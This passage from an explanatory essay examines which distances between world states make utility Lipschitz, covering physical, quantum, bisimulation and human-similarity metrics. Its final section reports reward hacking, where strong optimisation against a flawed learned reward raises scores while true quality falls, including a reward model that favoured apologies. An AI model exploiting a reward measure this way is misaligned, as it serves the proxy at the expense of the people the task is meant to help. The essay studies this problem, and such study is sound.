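One could object that this calculation treats identical molecules as distinguishable. Swapping two nitrogen molecules gives the same physical state, so a better distance would pair each molecule in the first state with one of the same kind in the second, using the pairing that makes the total distance smallest.

The objection is correct, and the improvement is large. At ordinary pressure, neighbouring air molecules are roughly 3.4 nanometres apart. After the air has circulated, each molecule's old position therefore has some molecule within a few nanometres of it. If we ignore the differences between nitrogen and oxygen, the distance between the two states falls to about

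√(10²²) × 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ m ≈ 340 m.

That is about 30 million times less than before. But with the K that the mutation requires, 340 metres still allows a change of more than five trillion years. Pairing atoms in the DNA as well could only reduce the mutation's distance, which would make K even larger.

Treating identical molecules as interchangeable leaves the rest of the microscopic detail in place. The air in a vase still has an immense number of ordinary arrangements that are physically different, and people have no reason to prefer one to another.

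### Counting bits

A computer would store both states as strings of bits, and the Hamming distance between two strings is the number of places where they differ. With 30 bits for each coordinate, enough to locate a molecule in the vase to within a third of a nanometre, the air needs 9 × 10²³ bits. About half of them change when the air circulates. If the code for C is 01 and the code for T is 11, the mutation changes one bit, so K is at least 65 years per bit. The bound for the air is then about 3 × 10²⁵ years.

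The Hamming distance also depends on the code. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so a thermometer that reads 7 °C instead of 8 °C is wrong by four bits, while one that reads 0 °C (0000) is wrong by only one. Some codes make neighbouring numbers always differ by one bit, but somebody has to decide which states should be neighbours before choosing such a code.

### Comparing averages

One way to ignore the arrangement of the air is to compare only averages, such as the density, temperature and chemical composition of each cubic millimetre. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, and random motion typically changes that number by about six parts in a billion. The two states of the vase are therefore almost identical by this measure.

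Unfortunately, so are the two fertilized eggs. A human egg is about a tenth of a millimetre across and fits easily inside one of the cubes. A cubic millimetre of watery tissue has about 10²⁰ atoms, and the mutation affects about 15 of them, so the averages are the same at any realistic precision. The two eggs are then at distance zero but lead to lives that differ by 65 years, so no finite K works.

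The problem affects every distance that depends only on a coarse description. Two states in the same cell are at distance zero, so utility can be Lipschitz only if it is constant within each cell. Le Lan and colleagues show that if states are grouped when their values differ by at most η, the values can still be discontinuous under the resulting distance. Utility would then satisfy only the weaker condition, with slack η.

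Someone could add the DNA sequence to the list of things to compare and leave out the air molecules. This would help, but the choice relies on knowing which details affect people's lives. Physics alone gives no reason to record 15 atoms in an egg and ignore 10²² molecules in a vase.

### Energy and work

The difference in energy between two states is easy to define but is a poor guide to how much they differ in value. The total energy of an isolated system never changes, so if somebody dies in a perfectly sealed and insulated room, the energy distance between the states before and after the death is zero.

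The work needed to get from one state to another looks more promising. But a metric must give the same distance in both directions, and knocking a vase off a table takes far less work than rebuilding it from the fragments. Adding together the work needed in each direction solves this.

The resulting distance places deaths and burst pipes far from the states that preceded them, because they are hard or impossible to undo, so a moderate K might be enough for many serious harms. But irreversible changes are often harmless, and this distance counts them as large too, including milk mixing into a cup of tea and air molecules moving around in the vase.

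### The trace distance

Quantum mechanics has a standard distance that gives every bounded utility a finite K. A density matrix, ρ, summarizes the probabilities of all possible measurement results for a system. If we treat utility as a measurable quantity, like energy, we can represent it by a matrix, U, whose eigenvalues are the possible utilities. The expected utility is then Tr(ρU), where the trace, Tr, sums a matrix's diagonal entries.

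To compare ρ with a second state, σ, let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of the difference ρ − σ, and let e₁, e₂, … be the matching eigenvectors, each of length 1. Then

Tr(ρU) − Tr(σU) = λ₁⟨e₁|U|e₁⟩ + λ₂⟨e₂|U|e₂⟩ + …

Each ⟨eᵢ|U|eᵢ⟩ is the expected utility of a system in state eᵢ. Its size cannot exceed ‖U‖, the largest absolute value that utility can take. Therefore

|Tr(ρU) − Tr(σU)| ≤ ‖U‖·(|λ₁| + |λ₂| + …) = ‖U‖·‖ρ − σ‖₁,

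where ‖ρ − σ‖₁ stands for the sum in brackets. The trace distance is half of this sum and lies between 0 and 1, so K is at most 2‖U‖.

The proof doesn't assume that U is smooth in any other sense, so it covers utilities with cliffs. In quantum mechanics, a system can be in a superposition of two states, such as a house with intact pipes and a house with burst ones. As the superposition shifts toward burst pipes, the probability of finding them rises gradually, and so does the expected loss. Again, only the probabilities change smoothly, and the two outcomes still differ just as much in value.

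The bound is useful when the trace distance is small. But the distance reaches its maximum whenever two states are orthogonal, meaning that some measurement could tell them apart with certainty. The positive eigenvalues of ρ − σ are then the eigenvalues of ρ, which are probabilities and add up to 1. The negative ones are the eigenvalues of σ with their signs reversed, so the absolute values of all the eigenvalues add up to 2. If utility runs from −50 to 50, the bound is 50 × 2 = 100, which is the entire range.

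The trace distance between two orthogonal states can't reflect whether they differ in one particle or in all of them. De Palma, Marvian and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantum Wasserstein Distance of Order 1*, explain this through unitary invariance, which means that applying the same reversible quantum operation to both states never changes the trace distance between them. Such an operation can turn a pair of orthogonal states that differ in one particle into a pair that differ in all of them.

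Large systems become orthogonal very easily. Suppose each of the 10²² molecules in the vase changes so slightly that its new state overlaps with its old one by a factor of 1 − 10⁻²⁰, where 1 would mean no change. If the molecules are independent, the overlap for the whole vase is

(1 − 10⁻²⁰)^(10²²) ≈ e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The trace distance between two vases of air can be almost exactly 1 even when no real instrument could detect the difference between them. By this measure, they are about as far apart as a living person and a dead one.

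This happens because the trace distance accounts for every possible set of values. It equals the largest difference in expected utility between ρ and σ over all utility functions with a range of 1. One such function is 1 if a particular air molecule is in the left half of the vase and 0 otherwise. Nobody has values like that, but a distance defined without reference to values can't exclude them.

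An advantage of unitary invariance is that the trace distance between two possible states of an isolated system stays constant as the system evolves. Small differences therefore never grow, and L = 1 in the earlier formula for smooth value functions, K_R/(1 − γL). The trace distance avoids sensitive dependence only because it already puts two eggs with different DNA at nearly the maximum distance on the first day.

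### Counting operations

Susskind (2018), in *Three Lectures on Complexity and Black Holes*, compares flipping a microscopic switch in a complicated machine with turning a new machine into a pile of rust. The usual distance between quantum states, the angle between them, is the same in both cases. Like the trace distance, this angle is greatest when the states are orthogonal.

Susskind prefers to count the simple operations needed to turn one state into the other. In a quantum computer, these are gates that each act on a few qubits (quantum bits). The smallest number of gates needed is the relative complexity of the two states. It is a metric if the reverse of every permitted gate is also permitted. Flipping the switch takes one gate, and rusting the machine takes an enormous number.

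Susskind expects that allowing a different set of simple gates would change large relative complexities only by a roughly constant factor, though he says he cannot prove it. If he is right, the change would be as harmless for K as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Relative complexity, unlike the trace distance, also grows over time. *The Second Law of Quantum Complexity* (2017) describes two systems that differ at first in a single qubit. The angle between their states starts at its maximum and stays there. If the system is chaotic, however, the relative complexity keeps growing until it would be extremely hard to turn one state into the other, much as one changed letter of DNA eventually leads to two very different adults. Measured by relative complexity, those adults are far apart, so a large difference in their well-being doesn't require a large K.

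The difficulty remains at the start, when the future depends on something small. If the switch controls a life-support machine, a single gate can decide whether a patient lives, so K must be at least the value of the patient's future per gate. Susskind designed relative complexity to measure how hard it is to get from one state to another, and the hardest changes are often not the worst. Moving the air in a room, for example, takes a vast number of gates but usually harms no one.

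### Counting changed parts

De Palma and colleagues solve the problem of orthogonal states by extending the Wasserstein distance to quantum systems. Their distance applies to a system of n parts, each with d basic states (qubits, if d = 2). Two states are neighbours if discarding some single part makes them identical. The quantum Wasserstein distance of order 1 between any two states is the smallest total weight needed to write their difference as a weighted sum of differences between neighbours.

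If every qubit is in a definite state, this distance is the Hamming distance. A row of n zeros is at distance 1 from the same row with one digit changed, and at distance n from a row of n ones. The trace distance is 1 in both cases. The new distance is at least the trace distance and at most n times it, and an operation on k parts can move a state by at most 2k (1.5k for qubits). The distances of independent subsystems add, so if each of two independent houses is at distance 10 from its counterpart in a second pair, the two pairs are at distance 20.

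K now has a simple meaning. It is the largest difference in expected utility between two neighbouring states, or in other words the most that a change confined to one part can do. The bound is

|Tr(ρU) − Tr(σU)| ≤ K·W₁(ρ, σ),

where W₁ is the new distance.

How useful this is depends on what people value. Suppose an error can affect any 10,000 of a million qubits, which moves the state by at most 15,000. If each qubit in state 1 adds 0.0001 units of utility, for a total of up to 100, then K is 0.0001 and the error can reduce utility by at most 1.5 units. If utility is instead 100 units when the first qubit is in state 1 and zero otherwise, then K is 100 and the bound is 1.5 million units. The largest possible loss is 100 units, which can occur if the error affects the first qubit.

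Many quantities in physics resemble the sum over all the qubits. *Learning quantum many-body systems from a few copies* (2021) calls a quantity regular if changing one site has little effect on it compared with its overall size. Sums of terms that each involve a few sites are typical examples. Entropy, a measure of disorder or uncertainty, is similarly robust. De Palma and colleagues note that an operation on one qubit can change a system's entropy by at most ln 4, or about 1.4, however many qubits the system has.

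Some human values may also work this way, such as the total amount of food in a warehouse with millions of sacks. But the genetics examples are more like the utility that depends on the first qubit. If each DNA letter and each air molecule counts as one part, K is at least 65 years per part, so the bound is again useless for a change to 10²² air molecules.

Differences that are invisible in every individual part can still count as large. De Palma and colleagues compare n qubits in maximally entangled pairs, whose measurement results are perfectly correlated, with n qubits in a completely random state. Each qubit on its own looks the same in both cases, but the distance between the two states is 3n/8. *Wasserstein Distances on Quantum Structures* (2025) describes a local version of the quantum Lipschitz constant, meant to reflect how well people could distinguish two states by examining small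 regions. This version could help with correlations that nobody notices, but not with a DNA letter, which is a small region that matters a great deal.

### What Debreu's theorem assumes

In 1954, the economist Gerard Debreu gave conditions under which a person's preferences have a continuous utility function. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) states the theorem in a form that assumes the preferences are continuous. In that form, a continuous total preorder on a second countable topological space always has a continuous utility function.

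A total preorder is a ranking that compares every pair of states, allows ties and is transitive. A topology is a notion of closeness without numerical distances that still determines whether a sequence of states approaches a limit. It is second countable if a countable collection of its open sets is enough to build all the others, as in ordinary space. The ranking is continuous if, for any state y, the limit of a converging sequence is at least as good as y whenever every state in the sequence is at least as good as y, and at most as good as y whenever every state in the sequence is at most as good as y.

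Some rankings fail this condition so badly that they have no utility function. Suppose somebody compares outcomes by health and uses wealth only to break ties, where both can take any value on a continuous scale. With health listed first, she prefers (5, 1) to (5, 0). But she ranks every outcome with less health, such as (4.999, 1), below (5, 0), however close it is to (5, 1).

Debreu's theorem takes a topology as given. If closeness means a small difference in degrees, the ranking of temperatures in the heated house is not continuous, because good settings just above freezing approach the bad one at 0 °C. If crossing the freezing point adds 50 to the distance, those settings no longer approach 0 °C. The ranking is then continuous and the theorem guarantees a continuous utility function, even though the owner's preferences have not changed.

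One can also derive the topology from the ranking itself. In this order topology, states are close when they are close in the ranking. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, notes that any ranking that has a utility function also has one that is continuous in this topology. Because the ranking defines which states are close, this result offers no independent test of whether similar physical states have similar value.

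Economists have run into the same issue when ranking futures with infinitely many generations. Peter Diamond proved that no ranking can satisfy three conditions together: swapping the welfare of two generations makes no difference, a gain for one generation with no loss to others is an improvement, and the ranking is continuous when the distance between two futures is the largest difference in welfare for any generation. Lars-Gunnar Svensson later found a ranking that meets the two ethical conditions and is continuous in a finer topology, where fewer sequences converge.

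Whether a sequence of futures approaches the original one can depend on how distance is measured. If every generation in the nth future is better off by 1/n, the futures approach the original when distance is the largest difference for any generation, because that difference shrinks to zero as n grows. They do not when distance is the sum of the differences over infinitely many generations, because that sum is always infinite. Estevan, Maura and Valero (2024), in *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity*, work out which topologies make a given ranking continuous. Each must be at least as fine as a topology derived from the ranking.

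Uyanik and Khan (2021) point out in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* that even when economists agree on the topology, they use several different continuity assumptions. One concerns mixtures of outcomes, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about gambles.

### From continuity to a finite K

A continuous utility function can still have a uselessly large K, because the same sequences can converge under two distances that give enormously different separations between states. *The Complexity Geometry of a Single Qubit* (2019), for example, compares the angle between quantum states with a smooth version of relative complexity. The same sequences of states converge under both measures, so the same utilities are continuous under both. But in systems with many qubits, the complexity distance between two states can be huge while the angle is small. A utility with a modest K for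 complexity may therefore have an enormous K for the angle.

Ok and Weaver (2021), in *Lipschitz Bernoulli utility functions*, find what a person's preferences must be like for her utility to be Lipschitz. The usual continuity condition isn't enough, because it doesn't refer to numerical distances. They replace it with the following condition. Suppose somebody prefers p to q. Now introduce a probability λ that she receives p′ instead of p, and the same probability that she would have received q′ instead of q. Her preference for the first option must survive whenever

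λ < c / (c + d),

where d is the distance between p′ and q′, and c is a positive number that depends only on p and q. When p′ and q′ are very similar, the limit is close to 1, so even a high chance of receiving one of them must not reverse her preference. If the preferences also satisfy the other usual axioms of expected utility, this condition holds exactly when they have a Lipschitz utility function.

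The owner of the heated house prefers 1 °C to 10 °C by 18 units. Let p′ be 0 °C, which bursts the pipes, and let q′ be 0.001 °C, which doesn't. Her preference reverses once λ exceeds about 0.15, because the risk of burst pipes then outweighs the saving on heating. If utility had K = 2 in degrees, c would be 18/2 = 9, and her preference could not reverse until λ reached at least 9/9.001, or about 0.9999. No positive c works in degrees, because her preference still reverses at about 0.15 however close q′ is to freezing.

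The extra 50 for crossing the freezing point raises d to 50.001 and lowers the limit to 9/59.001, or about 0.15, so her preferences satisfy the condition. Ok and Weaver interpret d as measuring how similar two prizes are, but anyone who applies their theorem has to choose d first.

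## Distances built from values, behaviour or human judgement

The distances that physics supplies either count harmless details or miss harmful ones. A better distance might take account of what people value. In the extreme case,

d(x, y) = |u(x) − u(y)|,

which gives K = 1 for any utility function u. But the resulting guarantee is empty. It amounts to the statement that an error worth 5 units of utility costs 5 units of utility, and nobody can work out that an error is worth 5 units without already knowing u.

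### Distances for a whole class of utilities

Suppose someone doesn't know the true utility function but knows that it belongs to some set F. She can define the distance between two states as the largest difference that any member of F assigns to them:

d_F(x, y) = the maximum of |f(x) − f(y)| over all f in F.

Every function in F has a K of at most 1 under this distance, so she gets the guarantee without knowing which one is true.

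For example, the owner of the heated house may know only that heating costs her between 1 and 3 units per degree and that burst pipes would cost her between 50 and 200. Then 10 °C and 9 °C are 3 units apart, because no utility in her set changes by more than that. The distance between 1 °C and 0 °C is 199, the highest possible cost of burst pipes minus the smallest saving on heating. Two arrangements of the air at the same temperature have a distance of zero.

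Suppose she rents the house to a tenant who may keep orchids, wine or tropical fish, each of which dies or spoils at a different temperature. To be safe, for every possible temperature she adds utility functions to F that drop by up to 200 units there. The distance between 10 °C and 9 °C rises from 3 to 199, and 10 °C and 9.999 °C are almost 200 apart. Adding functions to F never shortens a distance, and with enough of them d_F becomes a multiple of the identity metric.

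The same construction works for probability distributions. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a family of distances, each defined as the largest difference between two distributions in the expected value of any function in a given class. Functions with values between −1 and 1 give total variation, up to a constant factor. Functions with a Lipschitz constant K of at most 1 give the Wasserstein distance. Anyone who expects a Wasserstein error to give a useful bound on utility is therefore assuming that utility is Lipschitz.

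That assumption can fail even in a simple video game. Gelada and colleagues give the example of Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Without randomness, the paddle either reaches the ball or misses it, so the best achievable score is a step function of the paddle's position. No finite K works if we measure distance in pixels. Total variation gives a finite K, but it makes a paddle one pixel out of place as wrong as one at the other end of the screen.

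### Distances based on what happens next

A distance can also measure how differently two states behave. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same reward in both and gives the same probability of reaching each group of bisimilar states. Gelada and colleagues point out that the colours of the asteroids in the game Asteroids vary at random without affecting play, so two screens that differ only in those colours are bisimilar.

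This definition is all or nothing, so a savings account that pays 3% interest is not bisimilar to one that pays 3.0001%. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012, first appeared in 2004), Ferns, Panangaden and Precup replace it with a distance. The sequel, *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), explains that they wanted a distance because slight numerical differences in rewards or probabilities can lead to very different groups of bisimilar states.

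In the form that later papers use, the bisimulation metric is

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of [ |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ·W_d(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ].

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions, where d measures how far probability moves between states.

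The definition is recursive, because d appears on both sides. It can be solved by iteration. Setting every distance to zero and calculating the right-hand side gives the largest difference in immediate reward. Putting those distances back into the formula adds differences one step ahead, the next round adds differences two steps ahead, and so on. Because of the discount factor, each round adds less than the one before, and the distances approach a fixed point, which the formula leaves unchanged. Ferns and colleagues prove that this fixed point exists and that it puts two states at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds are enough to reduce the error in every distance to below 1% of the largest possible distance.

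Two newborns, one with the progeria mutation, show what this achieves. Suppose each year of life brings a reward of 1, one child lives for 80 years and the other for 15, and γ is 0.99 per year. Their rewards are the same for 15 years and differ by 1 in each of the next 65, so the distance between them on the first day is

0.99¹⁵ + 0.99¹⁶ + … + 0.99⁷⁹ ≈ 41.3.

This is also the difference in their discounted future value. The mutation now counts as a large change, although it affects only about 15 atoms in the egg.

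The distance between two arrangements of the air in the delivery room depends on how the model represents the weather. If the model predicts the effects of every molecule exactly, a different arrangement eventually leads to different storms and different people, and the distance adds up every resulting difference in reward over time. If the model treats the weather as random, both arrangements lead to nearly the same distribution of futures, so the distance is close to zero.

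### Why optimal value is 1-Lipschitz

The optimal value of a state, V*, is the expected discounted reward from that state onward for an agent that always acts as well as possible. Ferns and colleagues prove that bisimulation distance limits differences in V*. With the formula above, as *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates the result,

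|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

The proof compares two calculations round by round. Let Vₙ be the best value achievable in n steps and dₙ the distance after n rounds. Both start at zero, so the inequality holds at the start. Suppose it holds after n rounds for every pair of states. Moving probability from one state to another then changes the expected value of Vₙ by no more than the distance moved, so the expected values of Vₙ under two distributions differ by at most their Wasserstein distance. With one more step to go, the difference in value between s and s′ for any given action is at most

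|r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + γ·W_dₙ(P(s, a), P(s′, a)).

The best action may differ between the two states, but the maxima differ by at most the largest difference for any single action. That largest difference is at most dₙ₊₁(s, s′), so the inequality also holds after n + 1 rounds and in the limit.

The earlier bound on the value function, K_R/(1 − γL), fails when small differences in the state grow too fast. The bisimulation bound holds however fast they grow, because the bisimulation distance already accounts for that growth.

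The distance can also be much larger than the difference in value. Suppose one worker receives 90 today and a colleague receives 100 in a year, with γ = 0.9. Both payments are worth 90 now, but the distance is 90 + 0.9 × 100 = 180, because the rewards differ in both years and the differences cannot cancel. Taking the maximum over actions can increase the distance further. A ground-floor flat and a tenth-floor flat are far apart if jumping out of the window is an available action, even if nobody would choose it.

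Ferns and colleagues designed the metric for merging similar states. If every state in a group is within ε of one chosen member, the group's value in the simplified problem differs from each state's true value by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.9.

All of this requires knowing the detailed dynamics and the rewards (how good each moment is), but not V*, which takes more work to calculate.

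### Comparing the distances

Le Lan and colleagues ranked such distances by how finely they separate states. The identity metric is the finest, followed by a distance that is 0 for bisimilar states and 1 for all others, and then the bisimulation metric. Two others are coarser than these. One is lax bisimulation, which allows different actions to correspond, so that going left in one maze can match going right in its mirror image. The other is the largest difference between two states' optimal values for any one action, where an action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

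Their list also includes a class-based distance, which is the largest difference in action value under any policy (a rule for choosing actions). Every policy's values therefore have K = 1. Calculating this distance exactly may be intractable, and they approximate it with a sample of 50 policies.

Merging states with only roughly equal values can still make the values discontinuous, since two states worth 4.6 and 5.4 may end up at distance zero. Merging only states with exactly equal values avoids this.

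They then tested six distances on 100 randomly generated decision problems, each with 200 states and 5 actions. In one test, they revealed the optimal values of some states and predicted the value of every other state from its nearest revealed neighbour. Lax bisimulation did best, and the two all-or-nothing distances did badly because they isolated most states from one another. But lax bisimulation failed at predicting the values of individual actions, because it may match an action in one state with a different action in another. The distance based on optimal action values did best at that task, and also when the researchers merged states and solved the simplified problem.

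That success is of limited use, since anyone who can calculate the distance has already solved the problem. The lax result is more encouraging because its distance uses only rewards and dynamics. But random problems lack the structure of the real world, and the tests measured average errors, whereas K depends on the worst pair of states. The exact bisimulation metric also takes a lot of computation, which grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of states, so doubling the number of states multiplies the computation by about 32.

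### Later versions, with and without discounting

Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe lax bisimulation as a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and an action there, trying to expose a difference in reward. A matcher answers with the most similar action in the other state and chooses how to pair the possible next states. The distance is the total difference the challenger can expose.

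The game still makes sense when γ = 1, meaning that the future counts as much as the present, as many people think it should. But distances can then be infinite. If the rewards of two states differ by 0.01 at every step forever, the distance is 0.1 with γ = 0.9, 10 with γ = 0.999, and infinite with γ = 1. Zurek and colleagues work out when the distance stays finite and propose one-directional versions that are finite in more cases.

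Instead of calculating distances exactly, a neural network can learn a compact description of each state. Gelada and colleagues train one to predict the reward and the next compact description. Let L_R and L_P be its largest errors in these two predictions. If a policy's value has constant K in the compact description, then the true values of an action in two states differ by at most

K × (distance between the two descriptions) + 2(L_R + γ·K·L_P)/(1 − γ).

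This bound is Lipschitz up to a fixed slack, which is 1.1 when K = 5, γ = 0.9 and both errors are 0.01.

In practice, nobody can measure the largest error over all possible states. Gelada and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for average errors, but its slack is divided by how often the policy visits the two states. If the average errors are 0.01 and the policy spends a thousandth of its time in each state, the slack is 1,100. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 10, so the bound does not constrain the values of rare states. The learned description could therefore omit a cliff that the policy almost never approaches.

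### Grouping causes and effects by utility

Causal modelling also involves choosing which differences to ignore. Causal feature learning groups two causes if they give every effect the same probability, and groups two effects if they are equally likely under every cause. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that this can merge outcomes whose differences matter and separate outcomes whose differences don't.

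The main example is a person deciding whether to smoke, and which brand. The table gives the probability of dying at each age and, in brackets, the person's utility. The last column follows from the other figures.

| Choice | Before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 2.6% (−950) | 25% (1,100) | 69.8% (2,100) | 2.6% (2,150) | 1,772 |
| Another brand | 2.4% (−990) | 25% (1,050) | 70.2% (2,050) | 2.4% (2,145) | 1,729 |
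| Not smoking | 0.1% (−1,000) | 5% (1,000) | 94.8% (2,000) | 0.1% (2,050) | 1,947 |

The older method keeps the two kinds of cigarette apart because their probabilities differ slightly. It also merges death before 50 with death at 90 or later, since the two are equally likely whatever the person smokes.

Kinney and Watson group effects only if they have the same utility under every cause, so early and late deaths stay separate. They group causes by whether each one maximizes expected utility. Not smoking maximizes it and smoking either kind of cigarette doesn't, so the model's causes reduce to "smoker" and "non-smoker".

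These groups change with the person's utilities even if the medical facts stay the same. Suppose someone enjoys Marlboro enough to add 200 units to every outcome in that row. Marlboro's expected utility rises to 1,972, which makes it the best choice. It then has a group of its own, and not smoking joins the other brands. If a person cares only about reaching 70, the two oldest age groups merge.

Kinney and Watson also give an example in which two causes produce every effect with the same probabilities but have expected utilities of 4.5 and 7.5, because the person cares about the cause as well as the effect. The older method merges the two causes, which hides the difference in expected utility. Kinney and Watson then applied their own method to 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperatures in the Pacific, with a utility that strongly favoured temperatures near 26 °C. It picked out one distinct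 wind pattern, whereas the older method had found four.

The rule for causes is enough to find the best action, but it can hide how bad the others are. It would group taking a deadly poison with smoking, since neither is optimal. If not smoking became impossible, the simplified model would give no reason to choose cigarettes over poison. *Utility-Based Abstraction and Categorization* (2013), a conference paper from 1993, avoids this kind of problem by considering how much utility is lost when events are merged.

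One could object that such a method discovers nothing about the world and only repeats the interests of whoever supplied the utilities. Kinney and Watson reply that scientific discovery always depends on goals. That is a reasonable defence of the method as science, and the method still learns from the data which winds warm the sea. But their reply doesn't help someone who wants a distance because she is unsure of her utilities.

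### Wentworth and Shah on learning human similarity

Perhaps the distance can be learned instead of written by hand. In the debate over Grace's essay, Shah pointed out that simple hand-written rules for recognizing images or speech are fragile too, yet machine learning handles both tasks well. He expected it to learn good distances in the same way.

Wentworth objected that predicting images well is different from matching human judgements of which images are similar. If a system's distance measure places two outcomes close together that people consider far apart, an error that is small by that measure may be disastrous by human standards. Shah thought image classifiers' mistakes came from poor data. He predicted that a system that could also touch things, hear them and see how they respond would end up with roughly the human concept of a tree. Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values,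 which he thought were a different kind of concept.

Their deeper disagreement was about whether anyone could check that a system had learned the right distance. Wentworth said that people do not know the right distance even in human terms, so they could not tell a system that had learned it from one that had not. Shah answered that he was predicting what would happen, not offering a guarantee. Wentworth considered a safety method useless if nobody could verify it. He compared relying on one to designing the world's largest bridge by extrapolating from smaller ones, without running a simulation.

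Shah accepted that freezing a learned distance and then making the system much more capable could well go badly, but he expected the system to keep learning. He also preferred AI that tries to help, as a personal assistant does, to AI that guesses human values and maximizes them. Wentworth thought helping someone still requires concepts such as wanting, which are just as hard to pin down.

### Human and machine similarity judgements

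Later research supports Shah's prediction for everyday objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues of 4.7 million judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. The judgements came from people, a language model and a model that also processes images. For each source, 66 dimensions were enough to summarize the judgements, and the models' dimensions closely matched the human ones. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) found that even small language models tend to match the majority human view of which words are similar, although the distances inside the models did not capture human disagreement well.

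Moral concepts have been harder to match to human judgement. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) examined 23 language models using 251,334 crowd-sourced moral judgements. For each moral category, they averaged a model's internal activity over the most typical examples. People regard care and harm as opposites, but their averages pointed in broadly similar directions in 18 of the 23 models. The averages for sanctity and degradation were clearly opposed in all 23. Within each category, the correlation between how typical people rated an action and how close it was to the average never exceeded 0.55.

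The overlap between care and harm may partly reflect a shared subject, since both concern vulnerable people. It doesn't show that the models can't tell them apart. Li and colleagues got stronger evidence by training four models to give the human answers. Accuracy rose to between 69% and 78%, but the match between human and internal similarities barely changed. Training directly on similarity raised that match from about 0.05 to between 0.24 and 0.28, which is still low. So Wentworth was right that a model can give good answers while its internal similarities differ from human ones, but the second experiment suggests that the difference depends partly on training.

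Small changes in wording test for cliffs more directly. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between human moral ratings and those of GPT-3.5 over 464 scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words or letters in 30 of these scenarios to alter their meaning. Ratings ran from about −4 for very immoral to 4 for very moral.

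| Change | Human ratings | GPT-4o-mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to gain information → taking his hand | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |

Changing one letter moved the human rating by 3.42 points and the model's by 0.08. The model did respond to the third change, so it was not just ignoring the new wording. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and current models may well handle these sentences. But even for later models, a correlation of 0.95 on familiar cases will be weak evidence of how they handle the steepest changes. If one comparison in a million involved a cliff, 4.7 million judgements would include only about five, and a model could get them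 all wrong without noticeably lowering its average score.

### Is human similarity a distance at all?

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected geometric theories of similarity in 1977 because people's judgements are asymmetric and depend on context. For example, people tended to say that North Korea was more like China than China was like North Korea.

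Asymmetry matters little for a Lipschitz bound, which needs only one number for each pair, such as the average of the two judgements. Dependence on context is a more serious problem. A mosquito and a neighbour may seem close in a list of living things but far apart in a story about a lift. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a geometric distance can fit human judgements very well if the weights on its dimensions change with context. But each context then has its own distance and its own K, so using the bound requires knowing which context applies.

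Even a distance that perfectly matched human judgements of similarity might not make value smooth. Most people would call two fertilized eggs identical if they differed in only one letter of DNA, and someone who had never heard of burst pipes would see little difference between a house at 1 °C and one at 0 °C. Whether value is robust under human similarity, as Wentworth thought it might be, depends on what the people judging similarity know about the consequences of such small differences.

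### Learned rewards under optimisation

Reward models give a practical test of what happens when a system exploits a learned measure of value. Such a model, like the one in OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment, gives each answer x a score û(x), and the scores supply a distance, |û(x) − û(y)|. If û is within ε of true utility on both states, then

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ |û(x) − û(y)| + 2ε.

So true utility is approximately Lipschitz under the learned distance, with K = 1 and a slack of 2ε, but only where the reward model is accurate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) asks what guarantee remains when a reward model that fits the data well becomes a target for optimisation, which is the extremal Goodhart problem again.

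*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model has three possible answers, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the worst only 2% of the time. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. Suppose that only the worst answer has this feature, in full. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), where r is its reward and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

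| Strength of optimisation | Probability of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.82 |
| Strong (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.47 |

A little optimisation helps, because the reward correctly ranks the first answer above the second, but strong optimisation exploits the error. In real systems too, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the learned score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls, and the gap grows with the strength of optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

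Shah's reply that the system would keep learning is partly right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

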